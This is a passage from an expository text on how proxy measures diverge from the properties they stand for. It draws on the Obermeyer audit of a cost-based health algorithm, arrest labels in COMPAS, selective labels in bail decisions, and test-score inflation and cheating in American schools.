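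A proxy can also inflate without becoming useless. If every student's grades rise by the same amount, they still show who did best. Regulators often respond to inflation by adding new criteria or raising the bar, as the school does when it goes from 100 books to 150. The agents then adapt to the new requirements, and John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill. A regulator may find it hard to leave this cycle unless others do too. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

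Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose using several different proxies and changing them over time. John and colleagues agree that variety helps, but reply that a regulator who ranks agents consistently must in effect combine the proxies into one number, which agents can still game. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis, adding homework to the exam works if no mixture of tricks raises both marks more than studying does. A third mark that rewarded the same tricks would add nothing.

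The account by John and colleagues has two weaknesses as a general theory. They chose cases where something had gone wrong, so their collection cannot show how often proxies fail. They also claim that pressure makes a proxy diverge from its goal unless something counteracts it, which fits almost any outcome. To make a testable prediction, they would have to specify in advance which constraints are strong enough to prevent divergence.

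Their reply to the commentaries distinguishes open failures, in which the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to rewarding it, from closed failures, in which the rewards made it worse. If a chatbot test is a rough but useful guide to safety and nobody is training for it, a developer may do well to give the scores more weight. If engineers are already neglecting long conversations to raise their scores, giving the test more weight will make the neglect worse. High-scoring chatbots could give dangerous advice in either case, so to find out which is happening, the developer needs to compare the test with real conversations from before and after the bonus.

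## Audits that compare a decision system's proxy with the property

An audit checks a system that is already making decisions. The auditor collects the system's scores, finds a second and better measure of the property, and compares the two at each level of the score. The usual aim is to detect differential error between groups of people. If R is the score and H is the second measure, a score that means the same thing for groups A and B should satisfy

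E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B]

at every value of R. In words, people with equal scores should have the same average on the second measure, whichever group they belong to. A score that overstates everyone's need by the same amount passes this check, so the auditor also has to ask what the average should be.

Outsiders can rarely compare a decision system's proxy with the property it stands for, because companies keep their scores and training data private. The best-known audit was possible because a hospital gave researchers an algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

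### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments with their primary care doctors. The industry estimated that health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

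The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received a summary of the case and decided whether to recommend enrolment.

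The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that in advance, so health systems assumed that the sickest patients would, and the developer used cost to represent sickness. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that many data sets include cost and that it needs no cleaning, which makes it an attractive label.

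The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Their main second measure was the number of chronic conditions active in the year the algorithm was predicting. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 such conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney disease and anaemia.

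The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked it only against cost, the label it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can hold because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Across the whole sample, they had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients but only 12% higher costs. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, jobs and child care that make appointments difficult, doctors' biases, and patients' distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes,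 an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs, even though nobody was gaming the algorithm.

The bias is visible only when the auditor accounts for how sick the patients were. Without that step, an audit could have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up about 18% of those above the automatic threshold but only 12% of the sample.

To show the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated a correction. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient was sicker, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

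### Was the label to blame?

A gap at equal scores can appear even when the label is not at fault. Any imperfect score leaves some of each person's health unexplained, so regression to the mean will tend to make members of a sicker group sicker than other people with the same score. Black patients in the sample had 0.7 more active conditions than White patients on average. In the simplest model, with normal variables and a reliability of 0.5 in both groups, patients with equal scores would still differ by half of that, or 0.35 conditions. Even a score that carried no information about health would produce a gap of only 0.7 in this model, less than the gap of 1.0 found at the 97th percentile. The calculation is rough because counts of illnesses are far from normally distributed.

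Changing the label, which is what an algorithm is trained to predict, is a better test. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table gives the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

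| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The patients selected this way would have accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which care management is supposed to reduce.

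The new share, 26.7%, is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know at enrolment. It also replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, never the reverse. The 46.5% therefore indicates the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by fixing the label.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random at each level of the score. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as under random selection. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted health would have captured 7.6%. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were not solely responsible for these results, but human review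 of a biased score is evidently a weak safeguard.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training method stayed the same, so the original label caused most of the gap.

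A later analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), used a different statistic, based on how easily a program learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the two races differed significantly when predicted cost defined the risk, but not when predicted chronic conditions did. Among lower-risk patients, they differed under every label, including predicted chronic conditions.

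### What happened after the audit

The 84% reduction came from a trial on the developer's data, so it doesn't show what hospitals went on to use. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the developer to build a better label into a future version. Press reports identified the developer as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. That October, New York State's regulators wrote to tell UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the results were not discriminatory.

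In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule on such tools for hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. From May 2025 they had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule would probably have covered the cost algorithm, which used age and sex. But the algorithm's fault lay in its label, and a search for suspect inputs is poorly suited to finding that kind of fault.

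Voluntary guidance addresses labels more directly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that documentation for a health data set explain who chose the labels and how, and highlight labels at high risk of bias. Its examples of derived labels include health-care cost used to estimate need. A hospital that bought an algorithm trained on a data set documented this way would at least know which labels to audit.

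### A stroke diagnosis requires a visit

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it too comes from medical records, and an illness enters the records only if somebody seeks care and a doctor recognises it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, illustrated the problem with an algorithm that predicted which emergency patients would soon receive a diagnosis of stroke. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of heart disease, as expected, but also accidental injuries, benign breast lumps, colon cancer screening and sinusitis.

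It is hard to see how a breast lump could cause a stroke. More likely, people who have a lump or a blocked nose examined are people who go to the doctor. To be diagnosed with a stroke, a patient has to notice the symptoms, travel to a hospital and see a doctor who orders the right tests. The algorithm had learned to predict a mixture of having a stroke and using medical care.

Suppose 2% of people have a stroke in some period, whether or not they see doctors often. Hospitals record 90% of the strokes among frequent users of care and 60% among everyone else. The recorded rates are 1.8% and 1.2%, so an algorithm that predicts recorded strokes perfectly will rate frequent users as 50% more likely to have a stroke. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to scan would give more scans to people who already get many. It would also find more of their strokes, which would widen the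 difference in the next training data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms trained on health records can magnify existing errors for similar reasons.

Strokes are easier to audit because researchers can often infer afterwards that a patient had one, even if the first doctor missed it. Philip and Ozkaya (2024) did this for Florida in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* and found that doctors were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. An algorithm trained on the first diagnosis would have counted those missed strokes as healthy cases.

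### Arrests in place of crimes

American courts often use a risk score to help decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers train these tools on arrests or convictions. COMPAS, a widely studied tool sold by Northpointe, counts a person as a reoffender after "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness* that this definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

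Using arrests as a proxy for offending creates the same kind of problem as using medical costs. Suppose police arrest half of all offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person in each neighbourhood has a 20% chance of arrest, the first has a 40% chance of offending and the second has an 80% chance. A tool that perfectly predicts the chance of arrest gives both people the same score.

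There is good evidence that, for some offences, police enforce the law at different rates against people who behave the same way. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study of Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than White people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same amount of speeding. Both studies audit a label by comparing police records with a separate measure of the offence. Such audits are much harder for burglary or assault, which phone data do not capture.

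In the best-known dispute about COMPAS, both sides counted rearrests as reoffending, so neither could have detected a bias in the arrests themselves. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and White defendants with high scores went on to reoffend at the same rate. Later papers proved that a tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards when the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach seem right to argue that the two sides were disagreeing about what fairness means, which mathematics cannot settle.

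### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a perfect record of crimes would not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The decision the tool is supposed to improve also determines which outcomes appear in its training data.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. The judge can see that 50 of them have brought family to court and 50 have come alone. If released, 10% of the first group and 50% of the second would fail to return for trial. The judge releases the first group and jails the second. The court's records now contain 50 released defendants, five of whom failed to return, and a tool trained on these records will estimate a risk of 10% for all 100. If the court follows the tool and releases everyone, it should expect 30 failures instead of the 10 implied by the tool's estimate. The tool would have appeared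 accurate in any test on past cases, since those cases include only people whom the judge released.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. Defendants there come before whichever judge is on duty, so the judges see similar mixes of cases. Some judges release many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and checked which of them an algorithm would have jailed.

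For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 fail to return. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten were among the people who failed to return, jailing the ten would leave 80 released defendants and 11 failures, three fewer than the strict judge had with the same number released. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 of the defendants the algorithm chose from.

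This comparison can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judges. It provides no evidence about the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed, and it fails if some judges get easier cases than others. Kleinberg and colleagues' larger estimates were that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failure to appear in court. These estimates cover all defendants, so they also rely on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. Courts themselves record failures to appear, so uneven policing distorts that outcome less than it distorts arrests. If the study had used only rearrests, comparing judges would have solved the problem of missing outcomes, but the recorded outcomes would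 still have been biased.

Hospitals have selective labels too, since doctors know the result of a heart attack test only for patients they test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared shifts in which doctors ordered tests more or less readily, much as Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges. This supported their finding that doctors test some patients who don't need it and fail to test others who do. A hospital that simply cut back on testing would therefore reduce waste but could miss more heart attacks.

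### When more information makes a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving an algorithm all the available data can backfire when the label is biased. Developers often do this, expecting the algorithm to give no weight to whatever doesn't help. Extra information generally improves predictions of the label, but it may do so by helping the algorithm learn the label's errors.

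In a hypothetical example, half the residents of each of two neighbourhoods have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year, and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The example is limited to people whom police arrested in exactly one of the past two years.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
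| Chance of offending next year | 64% | 66% |
| Chance of arrest next year | 32% | 17% |

The residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood are slightly less likely to offend, because a year without an arrest is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch more offenders. But they are almost twice as likely to be arrested. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood data will predict arrests more accurately but rank people in the wrong order by their risk of offending. Without that data, it would give them all the same score, which is much closer to the truth.

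The general result concerns one extra feature that enters the prediction linearly. Suppose the feature is correlated with the label among people who are otherwise alike. If it is uncorrelated with the property among those people, or correlated in the opposite direction, leaving it out reduces the average squared error in predicting the property. If the label differs from the property only by independent noise, extra features do no harm and generally help, which is the assumption behind the conventional advice.

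Developers can calculate the correlation with the label, but they usually don't know the correlation with the property. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their result on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, but had to simulate the true offending. The algorithm without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. A court would therefore need to know how these likelihoods compare before deciding whether to include location, and the study doesn't establish that.

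The medical evidence is firmer because it includes a measure of health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of the hospital data that the 2019 audit had released. They trained two algorithms to predict future costs, one on 150 features and the other on 128, which left out past costs, race, age and sex. For every size of care programme they tried, the algorithm with fewer features selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. A hospital that can't obtain a better label than cost may therefore improve its choices by withholding some of the data from the algorithm.

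### A checklist for measures

Jacobs and Wallach argue that checks that social scientists have long known could have revealed many of these faults before anyone used the systems. They begin with reliability. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the measure was suspect regardless of what it was meant to measure.

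They then divide construct validity into seven aspects. Applied to the two labels, these give roughly the following results.

| Aspect and question | Cost as a measure of need | Arrest as a measure of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Face: are the results plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients usually cost more | Yes, at first sight |
| Content: does it cover the property and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care | No, it includes false arrests and omits undetected crimes |
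| Convergent: does it agree with sound measures of the same property? | In general, but less well across races | Mostly compared with other measures based on arrests |
| Discriminant: does it pick up something else? | Yes, racial differences in access | Yes, where police patrol |
| Predictive: does it predict related facts that it was not built from? | Equal costs go with unequal health | Hard to test without a record of crimes |
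| Hypothesis: does it fit what researchers already know? | It understates known racial gaps in health | Also hard to test |
| Consequential: what happens when people use it? | Sicker patients miss out on care | Heavier policing leads to higher scores |

The aspects overlap, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, and the list gives no weights, so a hospital cannot use it to decide how much bias to tolerate. The question about content is probably the most useful, because a developer can ask it before collecting any data. Anyone who asked what besides illness affects a patient's medical costs would soon have thought of access to care, though estimating how much it mattered still took an audit. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) has since applied the same framework to AI models that grade other models' output, where developers also tend to treat a convenient score as the quality it stands for.

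### The second measure is also a proxy

In the hospital study, the second measure, a count of recorded conditions, also had errors, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded conditions, however ill. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so their doctors probably had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the count understated how sick they were, and the real gap was wider than the audit reported. The laboratory results support the same conclusion and depend less on a doctor's judgement, although they exist only for patients who had the tests. When the likely error in the second measure would shrink the gap, as here, an auditor can trust the direction of the finding without knowing the gap's exact size.

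Agreement between the two measures can be more misleading than a gap. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against another that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Scores from COMPAS would probably correlate well with scores from any other tool trained on arrests, but the correlation would provide no information about crimes that police never see. An auditor choosing a second measure could start with a question Obermeyer asks in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on heart attacks: "How would we get the data if money were no object?" For crime, the answer might be confidential surveys of offenders and victims, whose errors differ from those in arrest data.

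The researchers in the hospital audit compared costs with illness, but the programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Those may not be the sickest patients, some of whom may be too ill for extra nursing and better-coordinated care to make much difference. Medical records can't show who would benefit most, because they show each patient's health with the programme or without it, but not both. To find out, the hospital would have to offer places at random to patients with a range of illnesses, then compare their later health with that of similar patients who received no offer.

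## Scores before and after rewards are attached to them

An audit at one point in time can show that a proxy does not match the property it stands for, but only a comparison over time can show whether rewards made the match worse. Much of the evidence comes from schools because many American pupils take both a high-stakes test, which has serious consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, and a low-stakes test of the same subject, which has none.

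### Comparing two tests

Suppose a state starts paying teachers bonuses for scores on its own reading test. Over four years the average score rises by 0.40 standard deviations, while the state's average on a low-stakes national test rises by 0.15. If both tests measure the same reading ability, any real improvement should appear in both. The other 0.25 is score inflation, which means a rise in scores without a matching rise in the property. In symbols,

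ΔM(high) − ΔM(low) = Δξ(high) − Δξ(low),

where Δ is the change over the period. The change in the property, ΔG, is the same for both tests and cancels out. A constant bias also cancels out, so the low-stakes test doesn't need to be accurate as long as its error stays the same.

A study done before the bonuses can't replace this comparison, as Campbell's remarks on achievement tests imply. Educational testing researchers Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton made the same argument in 2006, and *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for specialists, extends it to the many scores that accountability systems now derive from test results.

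Teachers can respond to a reward by teaching the subject more, by teaching only what the test covers, or by altering the scores. Another test can help tell these responses apart.

| Response | Rewarded test | New version of the rewarded test, under supervision | Different test of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the subject more | Rises | Gain remains | Rises |
| Teaching only what is tested | Rises | Gain remains | Rises little or not at all |
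| Altering scores | Rises | Gain disappears | Does not rise |

The multitask model predicts that teachers rewarded for test scores will teach only what is tested. Children who practise only the kinds of fractions on the test still learn something about fractions, but the score becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of everything the children know about mathematics.

### A district takes its old test again

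Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986, then switched to another, "Test B". The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the typical score of a pupil seven months into third grade.

In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. The following year, on Test B, the median fell to 3.7, partly because the publisher of Test B compared pupils with a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen back to 4.3. That year the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Schools had apparently become better at Test B and worse at Test C, which is hard to explain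 if both scores reflected only how much mathematics the pupils knew.

Pupils might not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both versions, and the reading and vocabulary results differed by only two points. Low effort therefore seems an unlikely explanation, as do altered answer sheets and memorised questions, neither of which would have helped on the parallel form. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect of any of these.

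A third group took a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. After the researchers used results from other districts to adjust for the test's greater difficulty, pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading. The evidence for reading is weaker, because in 1990 the median school did about equally well on Test B and Test C. In mathematics, the pattern closely matches the prediction in the table for teaching only what is tested.

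### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky began a school reform in 1990 that included a new state test, KIRIS, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Education Week (1994) reported that the fourth-grade average across five subjects rose from 26.4 points to 33.2 in one year, and the twelfth-grade average from 27.9 to 38.4.

In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains were real. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes federal test taken by samples of pupils. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP scores hardly changed. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large.

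Kentucky educators attributed the early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills, according to a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

Texas had similarly impressive results on its state test, the TAAS, which pupils had to pass to graduate from high school. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these results with NAEP scores. Between 1994 and 1998, White fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils improved even more on the TAAS, by up to 0.49, but by only 0.15 on NAEP. Reading scores also rose across the country, so little of the NAEP gain was specific to Texas.

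The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between White and Black pupils. In fourth-grade reading, the gap widened slightly on NAEP, to one standard deviation, but narrowed substantially on the TAAS, to about half that. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time on test preparation. Possibly the TAAS was also too easy to distinguish among the strongest pupils, which would make the gap look smaller. But an easy test would also limit average gains, so this can't explain why the TAAS gains were so large.

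Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's test looked much the same, so teachers could drill pupils on particular types of question. Klein and colleagues did not observe how much drilling took place, and they offer it only as a plausible explanation.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the TAAS mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on a separate mathematics test. For school averages, that correlation was 0.02, although the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. A parent choosing among these schools by TAAS results would have learned almost nothing about their results on the other mathematics test. With only 20 schools, the 95% interval for the 0.02 correlation runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, but even the top of that range is well below 0.71. The schools were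 not representative of Texas.

### Chicago raises the stakes

In 1996 Chicago began placing schools with low reading scores on probation and requiring pupils in some grades to reach minimum scores before moving up. Scores on the city's test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, rose substantially. The economist Brian Jacob warned in *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, that population changes could have affected the trend, for example if middle-class families had returned to the city's schools.

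Jacob's full study, *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), followed individual pupils' records and compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities. It still found large gains in mathematics and reading, but the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on a low-stakes state test. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, held some back in earlier grades than the rules required, and moved time away from science and social studies.

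The finding about effort means that "inflation" may be the wrong word for some gains. If pupils now attempt questions they used to leave blank, their scores rise without any new learning, but the old scores may have been too low and the new ones more accurate. Comparing results from two tests cannot distinguish greater effort from narrow teaching, so Jacob had to look at the individual questions.

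### Detecting altered answer sheets

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) developed a way to find Chicago teachers or administrators who had changed pupils' answers. The data covered every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the Iowa test from 1993 to 2000.

Cheating tends to leave two kinds of evidence. A class's scores jump in one year and then rise very little, or even fall, in the next, because the pupils never learned the material. The answers also look odd. Many pupils may give identical answers to a run of consecutive questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Honest classrooms sometimes show one of these patterns and occasionally show both. In its simplest form, the method counts the classrooms with both patterns and subtracts the number expected by chance:

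minimum number of cheating classrooms = B − N × S × A.

Here B is the number of classrooms with both patterns and N is the total number of classrooms. S is the share of classrooms with ordinary answers that have a jump and a slump, and A is the share of classrooms with ordinary score changes that have odd answers. Suppose there are 1,000 classrooms, S is 5% and A is 4%. Chance alone would produce both patterns in about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 classrooms. If 42 have both, at least 40 probably cheated.

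In the real data, Jacob and Levitt allowed the two patterns to be related even in honest classrooms. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4–5% of the total. This is a minimum, because the method misses teachers who allow extra time and often misses those who change only a few answers. In an earlier survey in North Carolina, 35% of teachers said they had witnessed cheating, but this included giving extra time and hints, and several teachers could have witnessed the same incident.

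Cheating also responded to the stakes. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils but did not rise in the others.

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classrooms, which took a different version of the Iowa test a few weeks after the original. Trained staff from the central office gave the retest and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points on the test in a school year.

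| Classrooms chosen because of | Change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | −16.2 |
| Odd answers only | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | −6.8 |
| Random selection (reading and mathematics combined) | −2.3 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | Slight rise |

The researchers sorted the classrooms before the retest, which makes this strong evidence that the method works. If pupils had stopped trying, scores should have fallen in every group. Regression to the mean should have lowered scores in all classrooms with large gains, including those with ordinary answers. The results for mathematics were less clear, since scores fell by more than 10 points in the suspected classrooms but also by 3.3 points in those with large gains and ordinary answers.

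Cheating on this scale can badly distort comparisons between teachers but probably explains little of the citywide rise. If 5% of classrooms each gained 16 points from altered answers, the city's average would rise by 0.8 points, or about half a month of normal progress. Cheating has been worse in other places. In 2011 Georgia state investigators reported it at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined.

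### Surgeons and the patients they accept

Schools can also raise their averages by changing who takes the test, as Chicago's special education placements may have done. Similarly, when states publish the death rates of surgeons' patients, surgeons can change which patients they operate on. New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. People usually call these publications report cards.

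Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon knows more about a patient than the records contain. For example, the records may list diabetes without showing how severe it is. A surgeon who turns down the most severe cases will have a better adjusted rate without getting better at surgery.

Suppose surgeons operate on 900 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 100 very sick patients, of whom 12% die. That makes 30 deaths, a rate of 3%. The surgeons then turn away 50 of the very sick patients, and deaths after surgery fall to 24 out of 950, or 2.5%. If 20% of the patients they turned away die without the operation, that adds 10 deaths, so total deaths rise from 30 to 34 even though the published rate has improved.

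To detect this, researchers have to follow everyone who might need surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They followed heart attack patients as well as bypass patients, because a heart attack is an emergency and report cards should have little effect on who is hospitalized for one. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

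After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, the study's measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5%. Heart attack patients showed no such decline. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the increase was entirely among those who had not been in hospital the year before.

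Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. The effect on their deaths is less certain, at 0.8 points in one analysis and not statistically significant in another. When the researchers used only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland for comparison, the rise in heart failure was smaller, about 1.5 points, but still significant.

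Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The researchers still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other studies were much more favourable. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths among elderly bypass patients had fallen by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Poorly rated hospitals changed their practices and highly rated ones gained patients, which is some evidence of how care had improved.

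Dranove and colleagues object that these studies counted only people who had the operation, so patient selection could have produced some of the improvement. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Hospitals in New York also began to record more risk factors, which lowers the adjusted rate even if the patients are no sicker.

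Surgeons may have selected healthier patients, and surgery may also have improved. A 4–5% drop in earlier hospital use seems too small to explain a two-fifths fall in the adjusted death rate, although earlier hospital use is a crude measure of illness. Bypass surgery probably did become safer for those who received it. But the death rate among bypass patients is a poor guide to whether people with heart disease were better off, because it leaves out the patients surgeons turned away.

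Keeping surgeons' report cards private might reduce both the temptation to select patients and the pressure to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviewed two studies and concluded that report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons treat, but only when the public can see them.

### The case for high stakes

Supporters of high-stakes tests can accept that scores are inflated and still argue that pupils learn more. In Texas, fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. A separate RAND team praised the state's NAEP results in the same year that Klein and colleagues questioned its TAAS scores. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the dispute. The two reports can be reconciled, since pupils can make real gains on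 NAEP while their gains on the TAAS are much larger and inflated.

Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but some people suspected that the state had raised them by excluding more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first thought.

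The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to sanction schools that missed targets for test scores. Some states already had similar systems, so the law changed less for them. In 2011, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared these states with the ones that had no such system. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP, a national test, by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no improvement in reading. Because NAEP had no consequences for schools, drilling pupils on the question types common on state tests is unlikely to explain the gain in mathematics.

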